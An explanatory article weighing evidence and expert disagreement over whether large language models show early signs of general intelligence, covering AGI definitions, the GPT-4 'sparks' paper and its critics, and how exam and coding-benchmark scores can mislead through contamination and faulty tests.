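# Do large language models show early signs of general intelligence? The evidence and the experts' disagreement

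## What "early signs of general intelligence" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad, flexible cognitive ability comparable to a human's, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Since 2023 the argument over whether such a machine exists has centred on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known services that run on LLMs. In March 2023 researchers at Microsoft wrote that the LLM GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, and people have argued ever since about whether they were right and what it would mean if they were.

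*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can work in almost any operation that would otherwise need a person. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, for the title of a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser describes the early AGI researchers as a stubborn minority who kept talking about thinking machines when most of their colleagues found the idea embarrassing. They used "general" to distinguish such machines from programs that did one thing, such as play chess.

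### How developers build a language model

Training starts with a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network predicts each token from those before it by giving every possible next token a probability. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty would have been about 0.1. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about France into the network. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the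 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that predicting the next word is a special task because it demands considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Being able to add, for instance, helps a model predict the last figure in a worked sum. Having seen the sum before also helps, and much of the dispute over LLMs is about how to tell which of the two explains a correct answer.

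Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which each of the model's outputs receives a numerical reward and an algorithm makes highly rewarded kinds of output more likely. In the version used for the first chatbots, the reward reflected which answers people preferred.

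Reasoning models were trained with a different reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It gave a base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer can check, and the model wrote 16 attempted solutions to each. A correct final answer and keeping to the required format each earned a reward, but nobody graded the reasoning steps. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts earn 1 and 12 earn 0, each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely.

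During this training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew much longer and began to include checks of earlier steps and changes of approach. But the training could reward only answers that a machine could verify, and the DeepSeek researchers found that the model did poorly in broader areas such as writing. They added more training stages to fix this before releasing DeepSeek-R1. The experiment is strong evidence that reinforcement learning improves performance on checkable problems, but it doesn't show how far the improvement extends to work that a program can't check.

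A model by itself only turns input into output. The harness is the software around it that supplies its inputs, tools and memory during a task. It runs the code that the model writes, fetches web pages, stores files and feeds the results back. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface and web access. Burnell and colleagues point out that the intelligence people attribute to a model depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often keep the parts secret and the results of testing a model alone would not represent what users experience. Any humans in the comparison should then have the same tools.

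The same researchers note that many current systems learn only during training or "in context", meaning from the text available to the model during the task. A user can explain the rules of an invented card game, and the model may then play it competently. But the weights do not change, so the next conversation starts without the rules unless the harness has saved notes.

### Three claims that often run together

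Someone who says that LLMs show signs of general intelligence may mean that current models already have it, that they have a partial form of it, or that they are a step toward it. "Early signs" fits the last two meanings equally well, which is one reason the phrase causes confusion.

Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig took the boldest position, arguing in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. They held that generality was the property that mattered, and that the chatbots of the day could discuss almost any topic, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages and pick up a new task from a few examples. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that sets out "levels of AGI", classed the same generation of chatbots as "Emerging AGI". They agreed that generality was crucial but also required reliability. In their view,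 a model that could write code or do mathematics but was not dependably correct was not yet reliable enough. The two groups agreed on what the chatbots could do, but disagreed on whether it amounted to AGI or only a partial form of it.

A claim of partial general intelligence is easy to defend if nobody says which part. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but no one considers it an early sign of general intelligence. The claim becomes worth testing once its defender names a range of abilities and a level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current abilities as "jagged", with high scores on difficult tests alongside failures at some basic tasks. Those failures are strong evidence against the claim that models already match human generality, but weak evidence against the claim that they have some of it.

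The path claim is a forecast about a method, so it needs different evidence. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs, markedly improved machine translation when it appeared in 2017. A translation program had no serious claim to partial general intelligence, but the design led to models that do far more than translate. Conversely, a model might have most human cognitive abilities and still be a dead end if the missing ones required a different design. Rising test scores cannot rule this out when the tests cover only abilities that the existing method already supplies.

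### Three definitions and one imagined system

Whether a system has general intelligence can depend on the definition. Consider a hypothetical system that drafts contracts, writes software and solves textbook problems better than 90% of professionals. It can learn a new format or set of rules within a conversation, but it retains nothing when the conversation ends. After a year in an office, it would know no more about the office than it did on the first morning.

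Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected ten definitions from psychologists and looked for what they had in common. They found an individual who interacts with an environment, has some goal there, and must adapt because the environment is not fully known in advance. Their summary was that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

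Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after every action. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one about a millionth. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1.

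IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in practically all the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher. This fits the ordinary idea of generality. More surprisingly, Legg and Hutter admit that they do not know whether a human would score much above some existing learning algorithms, because the brain is specialised for the information that human senses deliver. Nor can anyone calculate a score exactly, since no program can compute K for every case. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal as a basis for defining intelligence. This matters because a different weighting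 could change the order in which the same agents rank.

This formula gives the imagined office system a score rather than a yes or no, since it sets no threshold for "general" intelligence. The system gains reward when it can use a lesson within the same conversation, but loses reward when the lesson only becomes useful much later. Its knowledge of contract law adds very little to its score, because the formula gives little weight to worlds that take a long program to describe, such as one with contract law. In their informal discussion, Legg and Hutter also attribute the ability to handle a hard problem at once to experience, and reserve "intelligence" for adapting quickly to what is new. This is close to François Chollet's later definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a related complaint about today's models. He told Musser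 that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a human and would learn much better.

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by breadth and by performance compared with people. They define most performance levels as a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. Breadth is either narrow or general, and a system earns a general rating at a given level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. Physical tasks are not required.

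| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
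| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The office system performs at the Expert level, but whether it is narrow or general is harder to settle. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. If that learning has to last, the system is narrow, like a grammar checker, despite its thousands of uses. If learning within a conversation is enough, and if the system's excellence at text extends to most cognitive tasks, it is an Expert AGI. Morris and colleagues' ratings suggest the lenient reading, since they classed the chatbots of 2023 as general even though those did not retain what they learned in conversations either. But they leave open whether some tasks, such as learning, must be compulsory for a given level, and what share of tasks a system has to pass.

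The difficulty arises partly because the framework gives breadth only two values. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the framework for this and proposed five levels of generality instead. Google DeepMind's later framework is stricter about gaps in ability. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including learning, and say that a system that lags behind humans in any of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They add that a robust system should retain what it learns. The office system does not meet that standard, however good its contracts are.

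The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether the office system meets this definition depends on how much paid work consists of text, how much of it relies on what a worker learned last month, and whether a harness that stores notes can substitute for that learning. If physical work counts, the system fails, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI means to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The answer could also change without any change in the system, if employers reorganised jobs around assistants that forget and the system then outperformed people at more of the remaining work. Morris and colleagues like that the definition offers a possible yardstick and does not depend on how a machine works inside. They object that some tasks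 associated with intelligence have no clear economic value, and that law or custom may keep a capable system out of jobs it could do.

The economic definition has also been used commercially. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report by the news site The Information that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI added a financial condition, requiring the systems to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. Such a threshold may suit a contract, but it is close to useless as a measure of cognition, because profit depends on prices, competitors and costs as much as on what a machine can do.

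People can therefore agree on every fact about the office system and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

### Three ways a test score can mislead

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose 40 of an exam's 100 questions had been on public websites with their answers. A model that recalls those 40 and solves half of the remaining 60 scores 70, although its success rate on unfamiliar questions is 50%. Burnell and colleagues recommend private, held-out test sets for this reason, and note that many of the best existing benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) are fully public.

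Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet while it answers, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory, even if the score is accurate and free of contamination.

Performance is what a system does on a given test, and competence is the underlying ability that the test is meant to measure. Legg and Hutter describe a person with a great capacity to learn who has had little schooling. An ordinary intelligence test would rate that person too low, because it consists of one-off problems and relies partly on acquired knowledge. Similarly, a badly worded prompt or a poor harness can make a model look less capable than it is, while a shortcut that yields the right answer can make it look more capable. The same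 model may also solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a single striking success or absurd mistake is weak evidence about its competence.

### From March 2023 to September 2026

The Microsoft researchers published their GPT-4 paper in March 2023. Within nine months, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had published their essay, and Morris and colleagues had published their levels. By then, researchers had claimed both that general intelligence had arrived and that it existed in a partial form.

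*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) dates the era of reasoning models from 2024. It credits OpenAI's o1 and o3, along with DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, with showing that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, solving five of the six problems under competition-like conditions. Also in 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an AGI score based on ten abilities.

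By then the definition of AGI also had legal consequences, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved, under a long-standing clause in their partnership. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. TechRadar counted this among the most important changes in their new contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, wrote that the clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

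Earlier in 2026, a comment in *Nature* argued from the models' behaviour that human-level general intelligence was already here. In March, Burnell and colleagues published their ten faculties, arguing that the field still lacked a clear way to measure progress. On 3 September, OpenAI released its model Astra and said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Goertzel, whose book had brought the term into the field, tried the model and told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

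## First demonstrations: GPT-4 and the "sparks" paper

In September 2022, half a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, several people at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, watched a demonstration of the model. GPT-4 chose the right answer to a question from an American high-school biology exam and then explained it, giving correct reasons joined by "because". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, did not believe that it understood any of this. He told the radio programme *This American Life*, in the episode "Greetings, People of Earth", that he had taken it for a "correlation machine" that could not possibly grasp cause and effect.

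Microsoft then gave a limited number of its researchers access to GPT-4, on condition that they kept it secret. According to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), they had the model for six months, in a version that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned for public release. Microsoft was building GPT-4 into its Bing search engine at the time. Fourteen of the researchers wrote up their experiments in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, with the machine-learning theorist Sébastien Bubeck as lead author.

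Ronen Eldan, a mathematician in the group, was at first sure that language models repeated phrases without understanding them, and that a long enough conversation would expose this. He compared them to his wife, a psychologist, who once listened to a mathematics professor describe his research and replied with a phrase she had picked up from Eldan, "you're basically looking at the Johnson graph". The professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan told This American Life that after days of high-level mathematical discussion with GPT-4, he ran out of arguments for his view.

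### Why the team made up its own questions

Researchers usually assessed models with benchmarks. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck explained why his team didn't rely on them. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on, so any published test might have been in the data. Google's researchers had hidden a code in their BIG-bench test collection to detect this, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. Bubeck also thought the existing benchmarks were too easy and poorly suited to judging open-ended work. If a benchmark contains a human's film review and the model writes a different one, the difference alone doesn't show which is better.

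Another reason he distrusted human exams was that they don't test abilities all people are assumed to have. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon and scored higher than every human user of the practice website. But GPT-4 would not remember today's work tomorrow, and interviewers never check for that because the interviews were designed for people.

The team therefore invented tasks that it thought nobody had put online, and asked GPT-4 follow-up questions about its answers. This reduced the risk that GPT-4 was repeating an answer from its training data. But without a standard set of questions or a fixed scoring rule, the researchers had to judge for themselves what counted as a good answer.

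### The eggs, the unicorn and the cat

In one test, the researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. The older ChatGPT had suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square with gaps between them, and then adding the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, point upward on the bottle cap. Bubeck told This American Life that this was "absolutely the right answer" and that it did not appear online.

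ChatGPT's failure shows that the question was hard for an earlier model built on the same principle. To give a sensible plan, a model also needs some information about shape, size and fragility, in whatever form it stores this. But one list of objects can't show how far the ability extends. GPT-4 might have done as well with a football in place of the book, or it might have put the football at the bottom.

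The unicorn was a better experiment, because the researchers changed something and looked at the effect. Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents. Its code produced a crude but recognisable unicorn, with an oval body, four rectangles for legs and a small yellow triangle for a horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn from somewhere. So they deleted the code for the horn and turned the animal to face the other way. When they gave the altered code to a fresh session of GPT-4 and asked it to add a horn, it put the horn on the head.

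Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn". The edited drawing is evidence against the simplest alternative, that the model was reciting a stored program, since a recited program would probably have put the horn in its old position. But it doesn't show how the model found the head. The model may have had something like a picture of the whole animal, or it may have learned from other drawing code which shapes usually go where. Both would put the horn in the right place here, and would give different results only on more unusual drawings.

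Lee's favourite example tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. When both return, where does each think the cat is? GPT-4 correctly answered that John would think the cat was in the basket and Mark would think it was in the box. It added that the cat thinks it is in the box and that the box and basket think nothing, "since they are not sentient". Bubeck said he could not distinguish GPT-4's theory of mind from an adult's. This is the weakest of the three demonstrations, because the puzzle is a version of a well-known psychological test. The researchers had avoided benchmarks because GPT-4 might have seen the questions, but its training data could easily have included many discussions of the same story with different names.

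Bubeck also described inventing an API, a set of commands that one program uses to call another. He explained each command to GPT-4 in ordinary English and gave it a problem to solve with them, and it used them correctly. GPT-4 could not have memorised how to use these commands, because they did not exist until that day, although it will have seen thousands of similar ones.

### What GPT-4 could not do

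The researchers were open about GPT-4's failures. It played tic-tac-toe terribly and made mistakes adding two numbers. It also gave gate C2 as the location of the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, when the restaurant was in another part of the terminal.

GPT-4 had particular trouble with planning. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who wrote about the paper for *The New Yorker*, describes a test with the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between three rods one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. GPT-4 was given the rules and a puzzle that needed only five moves, and its answer was wrong. The standard puzzle takes three moves with two disks and seven with three, so a five-move version must start or end in an unusual arrangement, and a memorised solution to the standard game would not have helped.

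Bubeck's favourite example was to give GPT-4 an equation such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and ask it to change a single digit to reach a different total. If the target is 615, a person can try one digit after another and find that changing 21 to 22 works. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random, then made further mistakes in justifying that wrong choice. Bubeck attributed this to the way the model generates text. It produces one word at a time, with no separate stage for trying out an idea, and each word becomes part of the input for the next.

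Later models overcame much of this. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 can go back over their own steps, which GPT-4 failed to do in the equation test. It is also hard to see how a model could reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad without planning an argument several steps ahead. These models still generated text one token at a time, so Bubeck was wrong if he meant that this method alone ruled out planning. He had allowed for some change, however, suggesting that a system might need to generate text differently to revisit its mistakes.

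The software around a model can make up for other failures. It can run code to do the arithmetic and search the web to find the restaurant, and Bing already let GPT-4 search in 2023. Many current systems still forget earlier conversations unless this software saves notes. Bubeck's most demanding test was to prove a theorem that no human could prove, which he said would leave "no ambiguity". GPT-4 could not do this, but AI companies have since claimed new mathematical results for their models.

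### Objections and replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, responded the day after the paper appeared. He called it a press release "masquerading as science" and said that its main claim was too vague to test. He asked why a calculator or Siri would not also count as an early and incomplete version of AGI. He also pointed out that hallucination, reliability and complex planning remained unsolved problems. About a week earlier, in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, he had judged GPT-4 to be quantitatively better than its predecessors but not qualitatively different.

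His more serious complaint was about secrecy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, its architecture and how the company had built its training data. Without the data, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether a task was new to the model. In a remark that Marcus relayed, the computer scientist Ernest Davis added that OpenAI had begun to put users' experiments into its training data. A question that was new when a researcher typed it might therefore not be new to the next version.

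Outsiders could not repeat the tests either. Microsoft acknowledged that the public version of GPT-4 was less powerful than the one its researchers had used, according to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in Khaleej Times. If an outsider's unicorn drawing came out worse, the difference between the versions could explain it. In the same report, Carnegie Mellon University researcher Maarten Sap accused big companies of using the research paper format for PR. He noted that the GPT-4 paper's introduction described its approach as subjective and informal.

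The choice of examples is another problem. If a model solves a certain kind of puzzle on 20% of attempts, someone who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success, and that may be the attempt people remember and write down. The Microsoft team did publish failures, and Kamar said that GPT-4's behaviour was "not always consistent". But readers can't work out a success rate from a collection of successes and failures unless they know how many attempts the researchers made and how they chose which ones to include.

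The paper resembles a medical case report. One patient's recovery from a supposedly incurable disease shows that recovery is possible, but not how many patients recover or whether the treatment was responsible. Similarly, the unicorn example shows that a model trained mainly to predict text could write a program to draw a picture and repair it after someone had altered it, which many researchers, including some who worked on the paper, would have doubted before 2023. The team would have needed many tasks chosen in advance to learn how often GPT-4 could do such things, and controlled variations of the tasks or a look inside the model to learn why. Secrecy about GPT-4 is a bigger obstacle to answering those two questions than to showing that the model can do something, though it matters there too if that something is solving an unfamiliar problem.

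Bubeck largely agreed. On the Microsoft Research podcast, he compared studying GPT-4 to staring at a waterfall to understand the phases of water, and called for small controlled experiments instead. By his account, a network his group trained only on systems of equations with three variables failed on systems with four or five, but a second network, trained on the same equations plus Wikipedia, could solve the larger systems. Bubeck inferred that diverse data forces a network to find more general principles, which he called a "reasonable hypothesis" about GPT-4. The experiment gives better evidence about causes than the unicorn example because its two networks differ in one known way, but it concerns much smaller networks and a single type of problem.

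### Whose definition of intelligence?

The "sparks" paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1997 editorial, which describes it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and learning from experience. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna drew attention to this source in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote the editorial, with 52 signatories, to defend research on IQ during the controversy over the book *The Bell Curve*. It also discusses differences in average IQ scores between racial groups, which made it an unfortunate source for the definition.

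Borrowing the definition is also a scientific problem, because it was written to describe people, in whom these abilities tend to go together. Andrea Martin, who leads a research group on language and computation at a Max Planck institute, told The Register (2023) that general intelligence was "mainly predictive", meaning that a person's score on one test largely predicts their score on another. No one had shown that GPT-4's scores were related in this way, and it could discuss advanced mathematics yet fail a five-move puzzle. Bubeck had rejected job interviews as a test for much the same reason.

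GPT-4 also fell short of the paper's own standard for AGI. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), requires reasoning, planning and learning from experience at or above human level. GPT-4 planned badly and retained nothing from one session to the next. Bubeck responded by distinguishing "lowercase" AGI, which he thought GPT-4 had, from the uppercase kind, which would also need memory and the ability to learn. In an MIT talk quoted in Newport's *ChatGPT Can’t Plan. This Matters*, he said that if you care about solving problems, abstract thought, complex ideas and reasoning about new things, you have to call GPT-4 intelligent, but his list left out planning and lasting learning.

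Not all of his co-authors went as far. Lee would not say that GPT-4 truly understood anything, and Eldan called it an intellectual being but then said only that it could accomplish what an intelligent person can. Bubeck and Lee said they chose the word "sparks" because it would capture other researchers' imagination. It did, but it also let readers take the paper either as a claim about what GPT-4 already was or as a prediction about what would follow. Some support came from outside Microsoft. In *Computational linguist Bob Carpenter says LLMs are intelligent. Here's why* (2023), Carpenter also called GPT-4's behaviour a form of general intelligence and said that what it really lacked was long-term memory.

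### "Already here"

In October 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, dropped the qualification. They compared the chatbots of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but its users could program it for calculations its designers had never considered. They argued that a language model can similarly attempt any task a user can describe, whereas a narrow AI system does tasks its engineers chose in advance. In their example, a user can ask for "equiantonyms", an unfamiliar word, just by defining them as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate".

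Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but they considered these faults in a general system and said that fixing all of them would produce superintelligence. They also warned against reading too much into professional exam results, because developers may tune a model to the kinds of questions an exam contains. They attributed the reluctance to say "AGI" to four causes: reasonable doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economic consequences.

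Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that a good test of ability should override any requirement that an intelligent machine manipulate explicit symbols, because that is a rule about how the machine is built. They treated the claim that neural networks will never pass such a test as a prediction, which a pass would refute. The distinction is helpful, but it assumes that a good test exists, and they conceded that better tests were needed.

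Marcus and Davis's reply, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), accused them of lowering the bar. They had claimed that frontier models could competently do "pretty much any information task" that humans can do in language and that has measurable results. Marcus and Davis answered that the models could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or read and understand a full-length book. The original claim was plainly too strong as a description of 2023. But several of the counterexamples have aged badly, since they were failures of particular models and Marcus and Davis had not shown that they were permanent.

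Marcus and Davis also argued that generality is not intelligence. The World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers and now serves many other purposes, but nobody calls it an AGI. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the web only carries work done by people and programs, while a language model can do some of the work itself from a description. Their argument about the missing parts is stronger. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said that the most important parts of AGI already existed, and Marcus and Davis replied that no one can know which parts are most important before seeing a finished AGI. Planning with a detailed, lasting model of the world might be essential, and the LLMs of 2023 were weak at it.

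The comparison with ENIAC has a similar weakness. Computer scientists can state exactly what makes a computer general-purpose, so even a slow machine can qualify, but intelligence has no such agreed criterion. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig described general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions, where better measurement shows gradual improvement. They could still say a threshold had been crossed because by "general" they meant that users could give the model new tasks in words, whereas Marcus and Davis meant that it could do those tasks reliably.

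Neither side has changed its position since. According to Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, Agüera y Arcas argued in a 2025 book that LLMs are truly intelligent, not imitating intelligence. Three years after ChatGPT's release, Marcus wrote in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that LLMs' recurring technical problems were inherent to the technology, though he remained modestly optimistic that some other method would produce AGI.

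## Exams, benchmark totals and the search for a general factor

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's results on many exams written for people. The most famous was the bar exam, which American law graduates take before they can practise. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Exams seemed to offer stronger evidence than the "sparks" paper, because somebody else had written the questions and thousands of people had answered them under the same rules.

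### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam is worth 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays. The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito gave GPT-4 every section of the July 2022 exam. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, it earned 297 points, enough to pass even in Arizona, which has a high pass mark of 273.

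A percentile depends on the group a score is compared with. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out which group OpenAI had used. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The closest match he found was a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But February is when people who failed in July try again. Of the 710 people who sat the Illinois exam in February 2021, 426 were repeating it, and repeaters score much lower than first-timers.

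Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its centre and width from published averages and pass rates. On that curve, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the usual pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. So of every 100 candidates, 69 pass, and GPT-4 outscores 31 of those 69, or 45%.

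He also checked the score itself. In 50 new runs, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, almost exactly the 75.7% Katz and his colleagues had found. The essay score was harder to trust. The graders were lawyers, but they had no official marking guide or training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays GPT-4 had written. They compared its essays with sample answers from Maryland whose own marks are unknown.

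GPT-4's score depended surprisingly heavily on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when Martínez added instructions and several worked examples. Among July candidates, those scores correspond to the 70th and 95th percentiles. A human candidate's score would be unlikely to vary this much with the phrasing of the instructions, and it is unclear which score should count as GPT-4's ability.

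The correction matters more for claims about GPT-4's level than for claims about progress. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the improvement was enormous whichever comparison is used. But in Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI, a "Competent" system must reach the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. GPT-4 reaches that threshold when compared with everyone who sits the exam in July, but narrowly misses it when compared only with those who go on to become lawyers.

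### Questions the model may have seen

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, thought the percentile was the wrong thing to argue about. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, they started with problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions. Another researcher, Horace He, had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor tested it on problems from different dates that year and found that it regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September, but none from after 12 September.

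The competition's easy problems can hardly have become much harder in one week, so memorisation is by far the most likely explanation. GPT-4 could also produce a link to a problem's contest from the problem's title alone, without internet access.

OpenAI had used a crude method to check its exam questions for contamination. It took three random strings of 50 characters from each question and searched the training data for exact matches. The search could easily have missed a question that a website had published with different names and numbers.

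The evidence shows that GPT-4 could look like a competent programmer on old problems without being one, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had memorised the bar exam. AI Snake Oil noted that the bar exam was probably the only test on OpenAI's list with fresh questions, and that OpenAI's official Codeforces score came from recent problems, on which GPT-4 did very badly. It is unknown how much memorisation affected the other exam scores, because there was no clean way to sort their questions by date.

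Narayanan and Kapoor also object that bar exam questions resemble one another much more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so a model that has read thousands of them may need only shallow reasoning to answer one it has never seen. As with the job interviews that Bubeck distrusted, a model may pass without the other abilities that a human candidate would have. Martínez adds that the closed-book exam is effectively open-book for GPT-4, because so much of the law is already in its weights.

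The argument is right about exams as evidence of professional ability, but it is less convincing as an account of how GPT-4 found its answers. Human candidates also practise on old papers, and although Narayanan and Kapoor describe memorisation as a spectrum, any success can count as memorisation unless someone says in advance how similar an old question must be to the new one.

### Coding tests with broken questions

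Programming looks like a better subject for a benchmark, because a computer can test the answer by running it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request with the project's code from that time, and must change the code to resolve it. Hidden tests then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI paid for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were selected. Scores on this version became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

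By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether this was due to the models or the questions. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

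Many of the hidden tests depended on details that nobody had mentioned. In one case, the tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, the name the original programmer had chosen. An otherwise correct solution that used any other name failed. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs together. The model saw the report of only one, but the tests checked all three.

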